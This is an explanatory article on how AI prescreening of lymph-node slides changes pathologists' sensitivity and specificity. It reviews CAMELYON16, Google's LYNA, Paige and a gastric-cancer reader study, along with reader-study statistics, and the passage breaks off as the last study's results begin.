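# Pathologists' sensitivity and specificity with and without AI prescreening of lymph-node slides

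## How pathologists look for cancer in lymph nodes, and how their accuracy is measured

Lymph nodes filter the fluid that drains from the body's tissues. Cancer cells that break away from a tumour often travel in this fluid and settle in the nearest nodes. Surgeons therefore often remove some nodes along with the tumour. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, then examines thin, stained slices of the nodes for cancer that has spread (metastasis). The result helps determine the cancer's stage and treatment. Most nodes contain no cancer. Some contain only a few cancer cells, and pathologists miss some of these small deposits.

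In AI prescreening, software analyses a slide before the pathologist does, and marks regions, sorts the slide or sets it aside. Most of the research on whether this helps is on breast cancer. Caldonazzi, Rizzo and colleagues (2023), in *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*, found 23 studies of such software up to August 2022, 16 of which used nodes from breast-cancer patients.

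### Why surgeons take nodes out

Axillary dissection, the older operation for breast cancer, removes the armpit lymph nodes in bulk and does lasting harm. Ma, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *De-escalation of axillary surgery in clinically node-negative (cN0) breast cancer*, give rates of 15–30% for arm swelling and 20–40% for numbness or tingling. Sentinel-node biopsy is the smaller alternative. The sentinel node is the first node that fluid from the tumour reaches. To find it, the surgeon injects a radioactive tracer, a blue dye or both, and removes whichever nodes take up the tracer or dye, usually one or two. If these contain no cancer, the risk of metastasis in the remaining nodes is below 5%, and they can be left in place.

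Surgeons increasingly leave the remaining armpit nodes in place even when the sentinel node is positive. The ASCO Post's *Many Patients With Limited Sentinel Node–Positive Breast Cancer* (2026) reports the latest results of SENOMAC, a trial in 2,540 patients with one or two sentinel nodes containing large deposits of cancer. Five-year survival was 93.4% with full dissection and 94.4% without. Jana de Boniface, who led the trial, calls axillary surgery "a diagnostic instrument, not a therapeutic tool". If that is right, the operation's main purpose is to provide nodes for the pathologist to examine.

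### From node to slide

Fluid enters a lymph node through its fibrous capsule, flows into a narrow space just beneath, and seeps through tissue packed with lymphocytes, which are small cells with round, dark nuclei. A broad sheet of cancer cells stands out against this background even at low magnification, but a handful under the capsule is hard to spot. A normal node also contains many structures that look a little like cancer, including clusters of dividing lymphocytes (germinal centres), scavenger cells and small blood vessels.

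The laboratory slices each node, fixes the tissue in formalin and embeds it in blocks of paraffin wax. A technician shaves sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick from each block, mounts them on glass and stains them with haematoxylin and eosin (HE). A scanner can turn the resulting HE slide into a whole-slide image. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) asks for slices every 2 mm and at least one HE section, or "level", from the tissue. Many laboratories cut more levels. In *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16 Dutch laboratories and found that 13 looked at three levels, two at five and one at a single level. Their hospital in Utrecht uses five, which comes to about nine slides per patient specimen.

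Under the 2 mm rule, taking one section per slice puts sections 2 mm apart, so a round deposit wider than 2 mm has to cross at least one of them. A section will pass through a 1 mm deposit about half the time, and through a 0.2 mm deposit about one time in ten. Extra levels improve these odds, but slowly. van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that ten sections, five HE and five with an antibody stain, cover only 10% of a block. Even that figure looks too high, since ten sections of 0.004 mm add up to 2% of a 2 mm slice. *Recommendations for sentinel lymph node processing* describes 173 sentinel nodes that had been negative on routine examination. Examining ten levels per block revealed metastases in 22 of them.

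Software that analyzes HE slides cannot prevent these misses, because the cancer is not on the slide. It can only help when the cells are on the slide and the pathologist overlooks them, which also happens. About two thirds of sentinel specimens contain no metastasis, so the search is repetitive and usually finds nothing. Lobular carcinoma, a common type of breast cancer, is particularly easy to miss because it tends to spread as single cells instead of clumps. *Occult axillary lymph node metastases are of no prognostic significance* reports two cases in which pathologists missed large lobular metastases whose cells were scattered through the node.

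### Three sizes of deposit

Pathologists sort deposits by the size of the largest unbroken cluster of cancer cells, without adding separate clusters together. The size limits in the table come from CAP. The consequences come from Ma and colleagues and apply to breast cancer operated on before any drug treatment.

| Deposit | Size | Stage category | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | No larger than 0.2 mm, or fewer than 200 cells in one section | pN0(i+) | Doctors treat the node as negative |
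| Micrometastasis | Over 0.2 mm, up to 2 mm | pN1mi | No dissection for a single one without high-risk features; sometimes radiotherapy to the armpit |
| Macrometastasis | Over 2 mm | pN1 or higher | With one or two, many patients can avoid dissection if they have radiotherapy and drug treatment; with three or more, dissection |

Isolated tumour cells matter more in patients who had drug treatment before surgery, because they count as disease that survived the drugs and can change later treatment.

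The harm to a patient from a missed micrometastasis is less certain than the table suggests. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues write that patients with micrometastases generally need further treatment. *Pathological Diagnosis, Work-Up and Reporting of Breast Cancer*, a consensus statement from Central and Eastern Europe, states that the decision to give drug treatment is never based on a micrometastasis alone. The survival data are consistent with both views. In *Prognostic significance of occult lymph node metastases in breast cancer*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pooled 29 publications on metastases that the first examination had missed. Overall survival in these patients was about 3% lower, in relative terms, at five years and 10% lower at ten. But many of the older patients received no drug treatment, and in one of the largest trials the difference at five years was only 1.2 percentage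 points.

A rise in sensitivity matters a good deal if it comes from detecting more macrometastases, but for most breast-cancer patients it matters rather little if it comes from detecting more isolated tumour cells. A single overall percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Immunohistochemistry as a check

When an HE slide looks clean or doubtful, the laboratory can apply immunohistochemistry (IHC). An antibody binds to cytokeratin, a protein found in carcinoma cells but not in lymphocytes, and colours the carcinoma cells brown. The pathologist then looks for brown cells. In a large American trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, IHC revealed metastases in 349 (10.5%) of 3,326 patients whose HE slides were negative. Dutch guidelines require IHC whenever the HE slides are negative, while CAP leaves it optional.

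Most studies of prescreening use IHC to decide which readings were correct, so its weaknesses affect their results. It can only show tumour that is in the section. Some of the cells it stains brown are harmless, such as dendritic cells (part of the immune system) or benign breast cells that have travelled to the node. Other antibodies cause other errors. *Comparison of immunohistology using pan-CK and EMA*, on stomach cancer, shows one antibody failing to stain a patch of tumour in one node and staining ordinary germinal centres in another. Readers can also miss positives when they have the stain. In an Ohio State University study by Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026), *AI for pathologists*, six readers with both the HE and IHC slides found only 95.4% of the positives on average.

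In Utrecht, as in many hospitals, a pathologist who sees metastasis on the HE slide does not order immunohistochemistry (IHC), and the diagnosis stands. IHC can therefore reveal missed metastases but not false alarms, so van Dooijeweert and colleagues report no specificity. False alarms do occur. *Endosalpingiosis of Axillary Lymph Nodes* lists benign inclusions, such as mole cells and displaced breast tissue, that pathologists can mistake for metastasis, which can lead to needless surgery, radiotherapy or drugs.

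### What the software produces, and three ways to use it

LYDIA, a commercial program from DeepPath, is a fairly typical example. Its developers, Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues, describe it in *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (2026). The program divides the tissue into small square patches, and a neural network turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. Two classifiers use these numbers to estimate the probability that the patch contains tumour, one from the patch alone and the other also taking its neighbours into account. The program averages the two estimates, displays the results over the slide as a heat map, and outlines the regions above a cut-off for the pathologist. The developers used the highest patch probability as the score for the whole slide.

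The Metastasis Detection app from the company Visiopharm, which both the Utrecht and the Ohio State pathologists used, draws red, orange and yellow outlines at settings of 95%, 80% and 50%. Visiopharm warns against reading these percentages as confidence in the ordinary sense, so a red outline does not mean that 95 out of 100 such outlines contain cancer.

Laboratories can put this output to three quite different uses:

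- **Marking regions.** The pathologist opens every slide and sees the outlines or heat map on top of it.
- **Sorting slides.** The score decides which slide comes first, or which route it takes. Sinha, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology signal in whole slide image foundation models can automatically triage slides*, ranked each patient's slides by predicted tumour. The slides with tumour came out in the top two for patients with as many as 43 slides. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a confident malignant score lets a case skip review by a second pathologist.
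- **Setting slides aside unread.** Below a certain score, nobody looks. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) tested this for breast samples taken before surgery. The researchers chose their cut-off under the condition that every case below it be truly negative, then locked it. On new cases, 95.3% were.

A pathologist who reads slides marked by the software may still notice a metastasis that it missed, and can dismiss a false outline, but nobody will catch a metastasis missed on a slide that the software sets aside unread. False outlines are common. LYDIA's rate in breast nodes is 0.071 per square millimetre, or about four in an average node of 60 square millimetres. A pathologist can dismiss that many with little effort, but a system that sorted slides by whether they had any outline would be nearly useless at that rate, so it needs a stricter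 cut-off.

The Utrecht, Ohio State and LYDIA studies all tested marking, as have most studies that included pathologists. Good results from marking give little indication of how many metastases would be missed if some slides were never read by a pathologist.

### Counting right and wrong calls

Suppose a pathologist reads 1,000 slides, of which 300 contain metastasis, and the calls fall out like this (the numbers are invented):

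| | Metastasis present | No metastasis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 270 | 35 | 305 |
| Called negative | 30 | 665 | 695 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of slides with metastasis that the pathologist calls positive, here 270/300, or 90%. Specificity is the share of slides without metastasis that the pathologist calls negative, here 665/700, or 95%. Each is calculated within a single column, because the columns group slides by whether they truly contain metastasis.

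A doctor holding a report has to start from the call. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive calls that are right, 270/305 or 88.5%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative calls that are right, 665/695 or 95.7%. Because these run along the rows, they mix the two groups of slides, and so they depend on prevalence, the share of slides that contain metastasis. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $p$:

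$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)} \qquad NPV = \frac{Sp\,(1-p)}{Sp\,(1-p) + (1-Se)\,p}$$

Here is the same pathologist, with sensitivity fixed at 90% and specificity at 95%, in front of different piles of slides:

| Prevalence | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.9% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 88.5% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 97.7% | 80.3% |

The NPV of 99.8% in the top row is only 1.8 percentage points above the 98% that calling every slide negative without looking would achieve at 2% prevalence. An NPV means very little without the prevalence, and removing slides changes the prevalence among those that remain.

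In CONFIDENT-B, the Utrecht trial, pathologists had a negative predictive value (NPV) of 78.9% working alone and 88.2% with the software, but nearly all of this difference came from a difference in prevalence. The two groups read different patients' nodes, and metastases were present in 38% of the specimens in the first group and 25% in the second. At 25% prevalence, the unaided pathologists' sensitivity of 55.9% would give an NPV of 87.2% (specificity is 100% here by design).

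### The software's score and the pathologist's

A study can measure the accuracy of the software alone or of a pathologist using it, and the two results can differ greatly. Much of the literature measures only the software. Baumann, Carreño-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning computational pathology with clinical practice for colorectal cancer*, found nine studies on lymph nodes, only about 30% of which involved pathologists or clinical validation.

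In the software arm of CONFIDENT-B, ten specimens had a micrometastasis as their largest deposit. The app outlined the tumour in nine of them, and the pathologists using it identified eight. In one case, the app had drawn yellow and orange outlines, but the pathologist passed over them. The gap was wider with LYDIA, which detected between 94% and 100% of micrometastases, depending on the cancer, while pathologists using it called 85% of such slides positive.

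Both studies scored the software more leniently than the pathologists, so its higher sensitivity doesn't show that they simply got in the way. The software got credit for any outline that fell on tumour, however many false ones lay around it, while the pathologist had to commit to yes or no. Pathologists assisted by LYDIA had higher specificity than the software alone. They correctly called 92.5% of negative slides negative, compared with 83–88% for LYDIA at a cut-off that caught 99% of positive slides. Assistance can also introduce automation bias, in which readers accept a false result that they would have rejected on their own.

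### The crossover reader study

Researchers usually measure what the software adds with a crossover reader study. The same pathologists read the same slides twice, once with the software and once without, and the researchers score both readings against a reference standard. Because the readers and slides are the same in both conditions, the comparison is not biased by differences in skill between pathologists or by differences between patient groups, which were a problem in CONFIDENT-B.

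A pathologist who reads the same slides with and without AI may remember them the second time. The standard remedy is a washout period between the readings, which lasted two weeks in the Ohio State study and at least four in an earlier study of Google's LYNA software that Caldonazzi and colleagues describe. Brunyé, Konold and colleagues note that an earlier viewing might also speed up review, raise confidence and make the case seem easier. Having half of the readers start with the software and half without is better protection, because any advantage the second reading gains from the first then applies equally to both conditions.

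Not every study varies whether readers start with or without the software. At Ohio State, all six readers examined the 172 slides first with HE alone, then with HE and the software's map, and then with HE and IHC. The four LYDIA readers also began unaided, although the researchers shuffled the slides between sessions. In both studies, any effect of practice or memory would favour the software, and reading times are probably the most affected.

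The reference standard can also bias the result. Ideally, experts set it from IHC without seeing the software's output. The Ohio State researchers used the HE slide, the IHC slide and the software's own map together, so the map helped define the answers against which readers using it were scored. They also excluded equivocal cases, where a pathologist might most want a second opinion.

Routine work contains few metastases, so a study using a routine mix of slides would need a great many to measure sensitivity. Researchers therefore add more positive and difficult slides. LYDIA's published percentages imply that 75 of its 105 slides (71%) were positive, compared with 31% of specimens in CONFIDENT-B. Predictive values from such an enriched set do not apply to routine hospital work. Sensitivity and specificity should be more transferable, but they depend on which positive slides were included.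 LYDIA's percentages imply that its 75 positive slides comprised 30 with macrometastases, 30 with micrometastases and 15 with isolated tumour cells. Across all 75, readers' sensitivity rose from 77.3% without the software to 87.3% with it. When the 15 slides with isolated tumour cells are excluded, the same readers' sensitivity rose from 86.7% to 91.7%, half the overall gain.

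## The first measurements: CAMELYON16 and Google's LYNA

CAMELYON16, an open competition to write software that finds breast-cancer metastases in sentinel nodes, ran from November 2015 to November 2016. The organisers also tested pathologists on the same slides, but only without the software's help. Google then trained a program called LYNA (Lymph Node Assistant) on the competition's slides and in 2018 published a crossover study of pathologists reading with and without it. The software is now old, but researchers still use the pathologists' scores from CAMELYON16 as a benchmark.

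### The competition and its panel

The organisers collected 399 HE slides, one from each of 399 patients at two Dutch university hospitals. They excluded slides whose only tumour was isolated tumour cells. Competitors received 270 slides, with the metastases outlined, to develop their programs. The other 129 formed the test set, of which 80 had no metastasis, 22 had a macrometastasis and 27 had nothing larger than a micrometastasis. Pathologists set the reference standard by checking every slide, using IHC for the difficult ones and for all that looked negative on HE.

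Eleven pathologists from the Netherlands, one of them still in training, read the 129 glass test slides under an ordinary microscope. They had a two-hour limit, but anyone who ran over could finish. The median time was 120 minutes, or 56 seconds per slide. Another pathologist, who had no time limit, examined the scans at high magnification and marked every cluster of tumour cells. This took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide.

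| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 11, average | 62.8% | 98.5% | 0.810 |
| Panel, macrometastases only | 92.9% | 98.5% | 0.964 |
| Panel, micrometastases only | 38.3% | 98.5% | 0.685 |
| Pathologist without a time limit | 93.8% | 98.7% | 0.966 |
| Best program | | | 0.994 |
| Top five programs, average | | | 0.960 |

The panel missed few large metastases but most of the small ones. Even its best member missed ten of the 27 slides with only micrometastases. False positives were rare, at about one per reader. The pathologist without a time limit correctly identified 46 of the 49 positive slides but missed 27.6% of the individual metastases. The detection rate was higher for slides because a slide with several metastases counts as found once the reader has seen one of them.

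Twenty-three teams submitted 32 programs. The worst had an area under the curve of 0.556, which is close to guessing, while seven did significantly better than the panel. The winner, from Harvard Medical School and MIT, found as many individual metastases as the pathologist who had no time limit, with one false alarm per 80 normal slides. An earlier entry from the same team had an area under the curve of 0.923, and the organisers credit much of the improvement to a step that evened out differences in stain colour between slides.

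### What the area under the curve measures

The panel graded each slide as definitely normal, probably normal, equivocal, probably tumour or definitely tumour. To calculate sensitivity and specificity, the organisers counted the last three grades as positive. A stricter cutoff, such as counting only "definitely tumour" as positive, would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a reader who perfectly separates slides with tumour from those without, and 0.5 for one who guesses.

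The AUC also has a meaning in terms of pairs. Draw one slide with metastasis and one without, at random, and compare their scores $s_+$ and $s_-$. The AUC is the probability that the slide with metastasis has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$AUC = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_+ = s_-)$$

The CAMELYON16 test slides make 49 × 80 = 3,920 such pairs. The winning program's AUC of 0.994 means that it put about 24 of them in the wrong order.

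A pathologist who finds 31 of the 49 positive slides, raises one false alarm, and uses only the two end grades would put 2,449 of the 3,920 pairs in the right order and 18 in the wrong order. The other 1,453 would be ties, nearly all of them between a missed metastasis and a normal slide, both marked "definitely normal". With half credit for ties, the AUC is 0.810, the same as the panel's average. For any reader who gives only two grades, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. That average is 0.807 for the panel, so the three middle grades added almost nothing to its AUC.

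That is what one would expect when the task is to find something small, since a pathologist who has not noticed a deposit has no doubts to record. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem with radiologists searching CT scans for colon polyps. The radiologists gave no score where they saw nothing, so the statisticians had to enter zeros. Of the five readers chosen to illustrate the difficulty, three had a lower AUC with software even though their sensitivity rose by 13 to 22 percentage points. Mallett and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and specificity are better measures for this kind of task.

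The comparison of 0.994 with 0.810 therefore somewhat favors the program. It scores every slide on a fine scale and gets credit for ranking a faintly suspicious slide above a clean one, even if both fall below any cut-off a laboratory would use. A pathologist who overlooks the deposit gets half credit at most. But the winning program's lead did not depend on this. Every panel member's combination of sensitivity and specificity fell below the program's ROC curve, so at the same false-alarm rate as any of the eleven, the program would have found more of the positive slides.

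### The two-hour limit

The organisers set the limit at two hours after trials with four other pathologists, reasonably arguing that reading without a limit does not represent routine work. Golden called the limit unrealistically short in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Lymph Node Metastases From Breast Cancer*, an editorial that JAMA published with the results in December 2017. He added that pathologists rarely face 129 sentinel nodes in a row, and that in doubtful cases they ask for more sections or special stains. The panel had one HE slide per patient and could not order anything more. This probably mattered more for Dutch readers than for others, because in the Netherlands IHC follows every negative HE slide, which gives pathologists less reason to search the HE slide exhaustively.

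The pathologist without a time limit found 89% of the micrometastases, against the panel's 38%, but time was not the only difference. This was one experienced person, who worked on a screen instead of a microscope and was told to mark every cluster.

The unassisted half of Google's reader study is a more useful comparison. In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* (Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues, 2018), six American pathologists read at their normal pace, also from HE alone, and found 83% of micrometastases. Their average times for each type of slide work out to 106 seconds per slide, nearly twice as long as the panel took. However, the slides were different, and the Americans were more accustomed to deciding from HE, since they said they used IHC in roughly 10% of cases.

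Some evidence points the other way. The unaided pathologists in CONFIDENT-B reached only 55.9% in routine work, though their specimens had a different mix of deposit sizes. Google Research's *Applying Deep Learning to Metastatic Breast Cancer Detection* (2018) cites findings that a second review would change about one in four nodal staging classifications.

The test conditions very probably made the panel perform worse than pathologists do in practice, at least for micrometastases. It is impossible to say how much of that came from the time limit and how much from the single slide and the missing stains. The 38.3% is best read as a pathologist's sensitivity for micrometastases after about a minute on one HE section, with no IHC to follow. For macrometastases, the panel's sensitivity of 92.9% leaves much less room for this effect.

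Researchers still use the panel as a benchmark without these qualifications. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) reported in *PRET is a few-shot system for pan-cancer recognition without example training* that their system outperformed "11 pathologists" at detecting lymph-node metastases. PRET shows a general-purpose pathology model a few labelled slides, eight in this case, with no further training. The paper compares PRET's AUC of 0.987 on the CAMELYON16 test slides with the panel's 0.810. The eleven pathologists are the same people who read those slides under the two-hour limit a decade ago.

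PRET compares less favorably with the other reference points on the same slides. At a specificity of 98.75%, it had a sensitivity of 93.88%, detecting 46 of 49 positive slides with one false alarm. The pathologist without a time limit had the same sensitivity and specificity. The competition's winner had a slightly higher AUC, though its developers had 270 labelled slides to work with. PRET's advance is that it needs few examples, and its results add no new evidence about pathologists. Its AUC fell to 0.894 on CAMELYON17, a successor dataset with slides from more hospitals.

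### LYNA in the hands of six pathologists

Kohlberger, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection*, tested LYNA on its own. Its AUC was 0.99 on the CAMELYON16 test slides and 0.996 on 108 slides from another laboratory with a different scanner. They also found micrometastases in two slides labelled normal in the competition's data, so the reference standard had errors even though it was supported by IHC.

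Steiner and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, then tested the program with pathologists. Like LYDIA, LYNA scores a slide patch by patch, in squares 32 micrometres wide. For the study, it outlined high-confidence regions in cyan and moderate-confidence regions in green. To limit false outlines, the team showed at most three regions on a slide unless more than three were high-confidence. In a pilot study, they had tried a heat map in a separate window, but it did not save as much time.

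Of the 70 study slides, 24 were negative, 19 had micrometastases, 19 had macrometastases and 8 had isolated tumour cells. Three pathologists other than the six readers set the reference standard from HE and IHC. None of the readers specialised in breast pathology or used digital slides in daily work, though five had taken part in the pilot. Each read all 70 slides once with LYNA and once without, at least four weeks apart, and was randomly assigned which to do first. The researchers did not score detection on the slides with isolated tumour cells.

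With LYNA's assistance, mean sensitivity for micrometastases rose from 83.3% to 91.2%. Six readers each reviewed 19 slides in both modes, so correct readings rose from 95 to 104 out of 114. Five of the six readers improved. One slide accounts for most of the remaining errors. It held more than 200 scattered tumour cells but no solid cluster, and all six readers failed to call it a micrometastasis in either mode, although LYNA had outlined some of the cells. Several readers noticed isolated tumour cells or said they would order IHC. Without that slide, sensitivity would have risen from 88.0% to 96.3%.

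LYNA did not improve sensitivity for macrometastases. All the misses came from a single slide with poor contrast between a small, bland-looking tumour and the lymphocytes around it. Four of the six readers missed it without LYNA, and all six missed it with LYNA's green outline in view. Two extra misses on one slide prove little, but an outline doesn't guarantee that a pathologist will accept the area inside it as tumour. For micrometastases and macrometastases together, sensitivity rose from 89.9% to 93.0%, entirely because of the gain on micrometastases.

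Specificity had almost no room to improve. The six readers made one false-positive call in 144 unassisted readings of negative slides and none with assistance. LYNA drew outlines on eight of the 24 negative slides, including a high-confidence one around dead fat, and the readers dismissed them all.

LYNA alone had an AUC of 0.990 on these slides, or 0.985 when only micrometastases and negative slides were included. Some unassisted readers were less sensitive than the program. With assistance, all six lay above its ROC curve, so LYNA alone could have matched their sensitivity only by raising more false alarms. It outlined something on every slide with tumour, but also on a third of the negative slides. The pathologists could reject the false outlines, and the correct ones led them to small deposits they would otherwise have missed. LYDIA's readers later showed the same general pattern.

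### Reading times

| Slide type | Unassisted | With LYNA | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 137 s | 111 s | 0.018 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 145 s | 124 s | 0.21 |
| Micrometastasis | 117 s | 61 s | 0.002 |
| Macrometastasis | 39 s | 34 s | 0.46 |

Reading time for micrometastases fell by almost half with LYNA, which makes sense if most of the work is finding the deposit. There was little time to save on macrometastases, which are obvious within seconds. Readers also rated micrometastasis slides much easier with LYNA, at 83.6 on a scale of 0 to 100 compared with 63.1 without it.

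Negative slides matter most for workload because most of a laboratory's lymph-node slides are negative. Steiner and colleagues estimated an overall time saving of about 20% in practice, assuming that 75% of slides are negative. Pathologists can save this time only by searching less, which is safe only if the software has missed nothing. The study could not test what happens when the software misses a slide's tumour entirely, because LYNA had outlined something on every slide that contained tumour.

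Practice made readers 23 seconds faster on negative slides in their second session, whichever mode came second, which was nearly as much as the 26 seconds LYNA saved. The analysis could separate the two effects because the starting order was balanced. If everyone had started unassisted, as in the Ohio State and LYDIA studies, LYNA would have appeared to save about 49 seconds, almost double the real saving.

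### Why 420 readings are not 420 observations

Six pathologists reading 70 slides produce 420 readings in each mode. These readings contain much less information than 420 independent tests of the software would. Multireader multicase (MRMC) analysis is the family of statistical methods designed for this situation.

A study's result depends on two draws of the lottery. Another six pathologists might have been sharper or less attentive, and another 70 slides might have contained easier or harder deposits. Suppose $r$ readers each read $n$ slides, and write $\sigma_R^2$ for the variation between readers, $\sigma_S^2$ for the variation between slides and $\sigma_E^2$ for everything else. The uncertainty in the average score is then roughly

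$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{rn}$$

Only the last term shrinks with the total number of readings. Recruiting more pathologists does not reduce the middle term. If a thousand pathologists read LYNA's 19 micrometastasis slides, we would know almost exactly how hard those slides are, but we would still be uncertain how hard another 19 would be.

In LYNA's results, pathologists' readings of the same slide were strongly correlated. Unassisted readers missed one micrometastasis in six. If their readings were independent, all six readers would miss the same slide about once in 46,656 slides ($6^6$), but this happened in a set of 19.

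Treating the 114 unassisted readings as independent gives a sensitivity of 83.3% with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Steiner and colleagues report almost exactly this interval, 76.4% to 90.2%. The margin is wider after allowing for repeated readings of the same slide. Six of the 19 misses were on one slide, and even if the other 13 were on 13 different slides, the most even spread possible, the margin would be about 10 points. Differences between readers would widen it further. If all six readers had always agreed, there would in effect be only 19 observations, one per slide, and the margin would be about 17 points. According to *Docs are ROCs* (2020), researchers who pool readers' sensitivity and specificity almost always base the interval on the number of cases and ignore the number of readers.

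The comparison between reading with and without software is on firmer ground than either sensitivity alone. A slide that is equally hard in both modes lowers both scores and drops out of the difference. What remains is the extent to which the benefit itself varies. A standard MRMC model, set out in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, has a term for this:

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}$$

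Here $\hat\theta_{ij}$ is the score (usually the AUC) of reader $j$ in mode $i$, $\mu$ is the overall level, $\tau_i$ is the effect of the mode, and $R_j$ is the reader's general ability. The term $(\tau R)_{ij}$ allows the software to help some readers more than others. The errors $\epsilon_{ij}$ are correlated because every reader sees the same cases.

The CAMELYON16 organisers used a method of this kind, so the P value for the winner's advantage over the panel (P < 0.001) allows for chance in both readers and slides. Steiner and colleagues fitted a related model to the individual readings, which accounted for reader skill, slide difficulty, assistance and session (first or second). Comparing the model's fit with and without assistance gave P = 0.023 for micrometastases. They don't mention a term that lets the benefit vary between readers or slides, so this P value may be a little too low.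 A gain of nine readings, shared among five of six pathologists, is decent evidence that LYNA helped, but the size of the benefit remains quite uncertain.

No formula can correct for unrepresentative readers or slides. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that the readers must resemble the product's intended users, and the slides must come from patients like those it is meant for. Six readers is typical, and was the median in the review *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, where 69% of studies had fewer than ten.

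Pooling several studies does not remove the difficulty either, unless they publish each reader's call on each case. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled studies of lung nodules on CT scans, none of which published those calls, and states that its confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

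## Reader studies in which AI raised sensitivity: breast nodes and gastric nodes

Steiner and colleagues' six readers recognised micrometastases in nine more of their 114 readings with LYNA's help. Two later studies found larger gains. A 2022 study at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan tested software on nodes from stomach cancer, and a 2024 study tested software from the company Paige on breast nodes. Both used slide sets with many small deposits, which accounts for much of the gain. The Chang Gung readers also made more false-positive calls with the software than without it, unlike the readers who used LYNA.

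### The Paige study

Paige trained its program on more than 32,000 slides of sentinel nodes from over 8,000 patients, using the existing pathology reports as labels. In *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists Increase Diagnostic Accuracy and Efficiency*, Retamero, Gulturk and colleagues (2024) had three pathologists read 167 slides on screen twice, three weeks apart, once with the program's highlights and once without. Ninety-eight slides were benign and 69 contained metastases, and the researchers deliberately included many difficult ones.

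Two of the three pathologists improved significantly. Their average sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 93.5%, an average of about 13 more of the 69 positive slides each. The 19-point gain that Paige advertises excludes the third pathologist, whose sensitivity did not change significantly. If it didn't change at all, the average gain for all three was 12.7 points. The third pathologist may have had less room to improve. With only three readers, a hospital has little basis for guessing which of them its own pathologists would resemble.

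The researchers also measured specificity, but neither the abstract nor Paige's summary of the study includes the result. This is unfortunate, because 98 benign slides is a reasonable number for measuring it. The readers did have to deal with false highlights. Sectra's *Paige Breast Lymph Node*, a product listing, gives the software alone a specificity of 85% on a different set of 685 slides. At that rate, the software would mark about 15 of the 98 benign slides.

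Paige reports an NPV of 94.9% for the program alone. If that figure comes from the same 167 slides, the program missed at most five of the 69 positive ones, because a sixth miss would lower the NPV to 94.2% even if it called every benign slide correctly. With assistance, the two readers who improved still missed four or five slides each, so they were about as good as the software at finding metastases, and probably no better.

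Average reading time fell from 129 seconds per slide to 58, a saving of 55%. Steiner and colleagues had estimated a saving of about 20% for LYNA in practice. The order of the readings may be one reason for the difference. The abstract describes the order as randomised, but Paige's summary describes an unassisted reading followed by an assisted one, then adds that the researchers randomised the mode. If the unassisted reading came first, some of the 71 seconds saved would be due to practice, which saved 23 seconds on negative slides in the LYNA study. In an interview in *Cancer Diagnostics in the Age of AI* (Bristow, 2024), Juan Antonio Retamero himself gave a lower range of 25–50% for laboratories that use such tools.

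Retamero is a vice-president at Paige, and the Retamero paper lists 11 of its 16 authors as company staff. On its page about the study, Paige says it designed the study. The results led the US Food and Drug Administration to give the software a "breakthrough" designation in 2023, which speeds up its review but is not an approval. None of this makes the results wrong, but whoever designs such a study chooses how many difficult slides to include, and the size of the gain depends heavily on that choice.

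### Why stomach cancer is a harder test

A stomach-cancer operation yields far more nodes than a sentinel-node biopsy, with an average of about 38 at Chang Gung's hospital in Linkou. The cancer's stage depends on how many nodes contain metastases. More than 40% of stomach cancers are of the diffuse or mixed type, whose cells often spread singly or in loose groups and can look like lymphocytes or histiocytes (the node's scavenger cells).

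*Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that outlines every node on a slide, labels each one positive or negative, highlights the suspicious area and adds up the counts. The team trained it on 5,907 images of nodes that pathologists had labelled only as positive or negative, so the pathologists did not have to outline the tumour in each. Several authors worked for aetherAI, a company in Taipei, and all six pathologists who later tested the program were co-authors.

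On its own, the program was less accurate than the pathologists. In a test on 1,156 nodes, it found 89.2% of the positive ones, while four pathologists found between 93.2% and 98.0%. The pathologists had disagreed about 48 of the nodes, so three of them reread those 48 with the program's output in view. Their combined misses fell from 45 to 17 and their false positives from 15 to 6. A less accurate program can still help pathologists if it makes different mistakes from theirs. However, nobody reread the 48 nodes without the program, and a second look at nodes known to be controversial might have corrected some of the errors by itself.

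### The Chang Gung reader study

In the main experiment, six pathologists read 80 slides with and without the program, two to three weeks apart. Three of the six had taken part in the rereading. The percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of readings, six for each slide.

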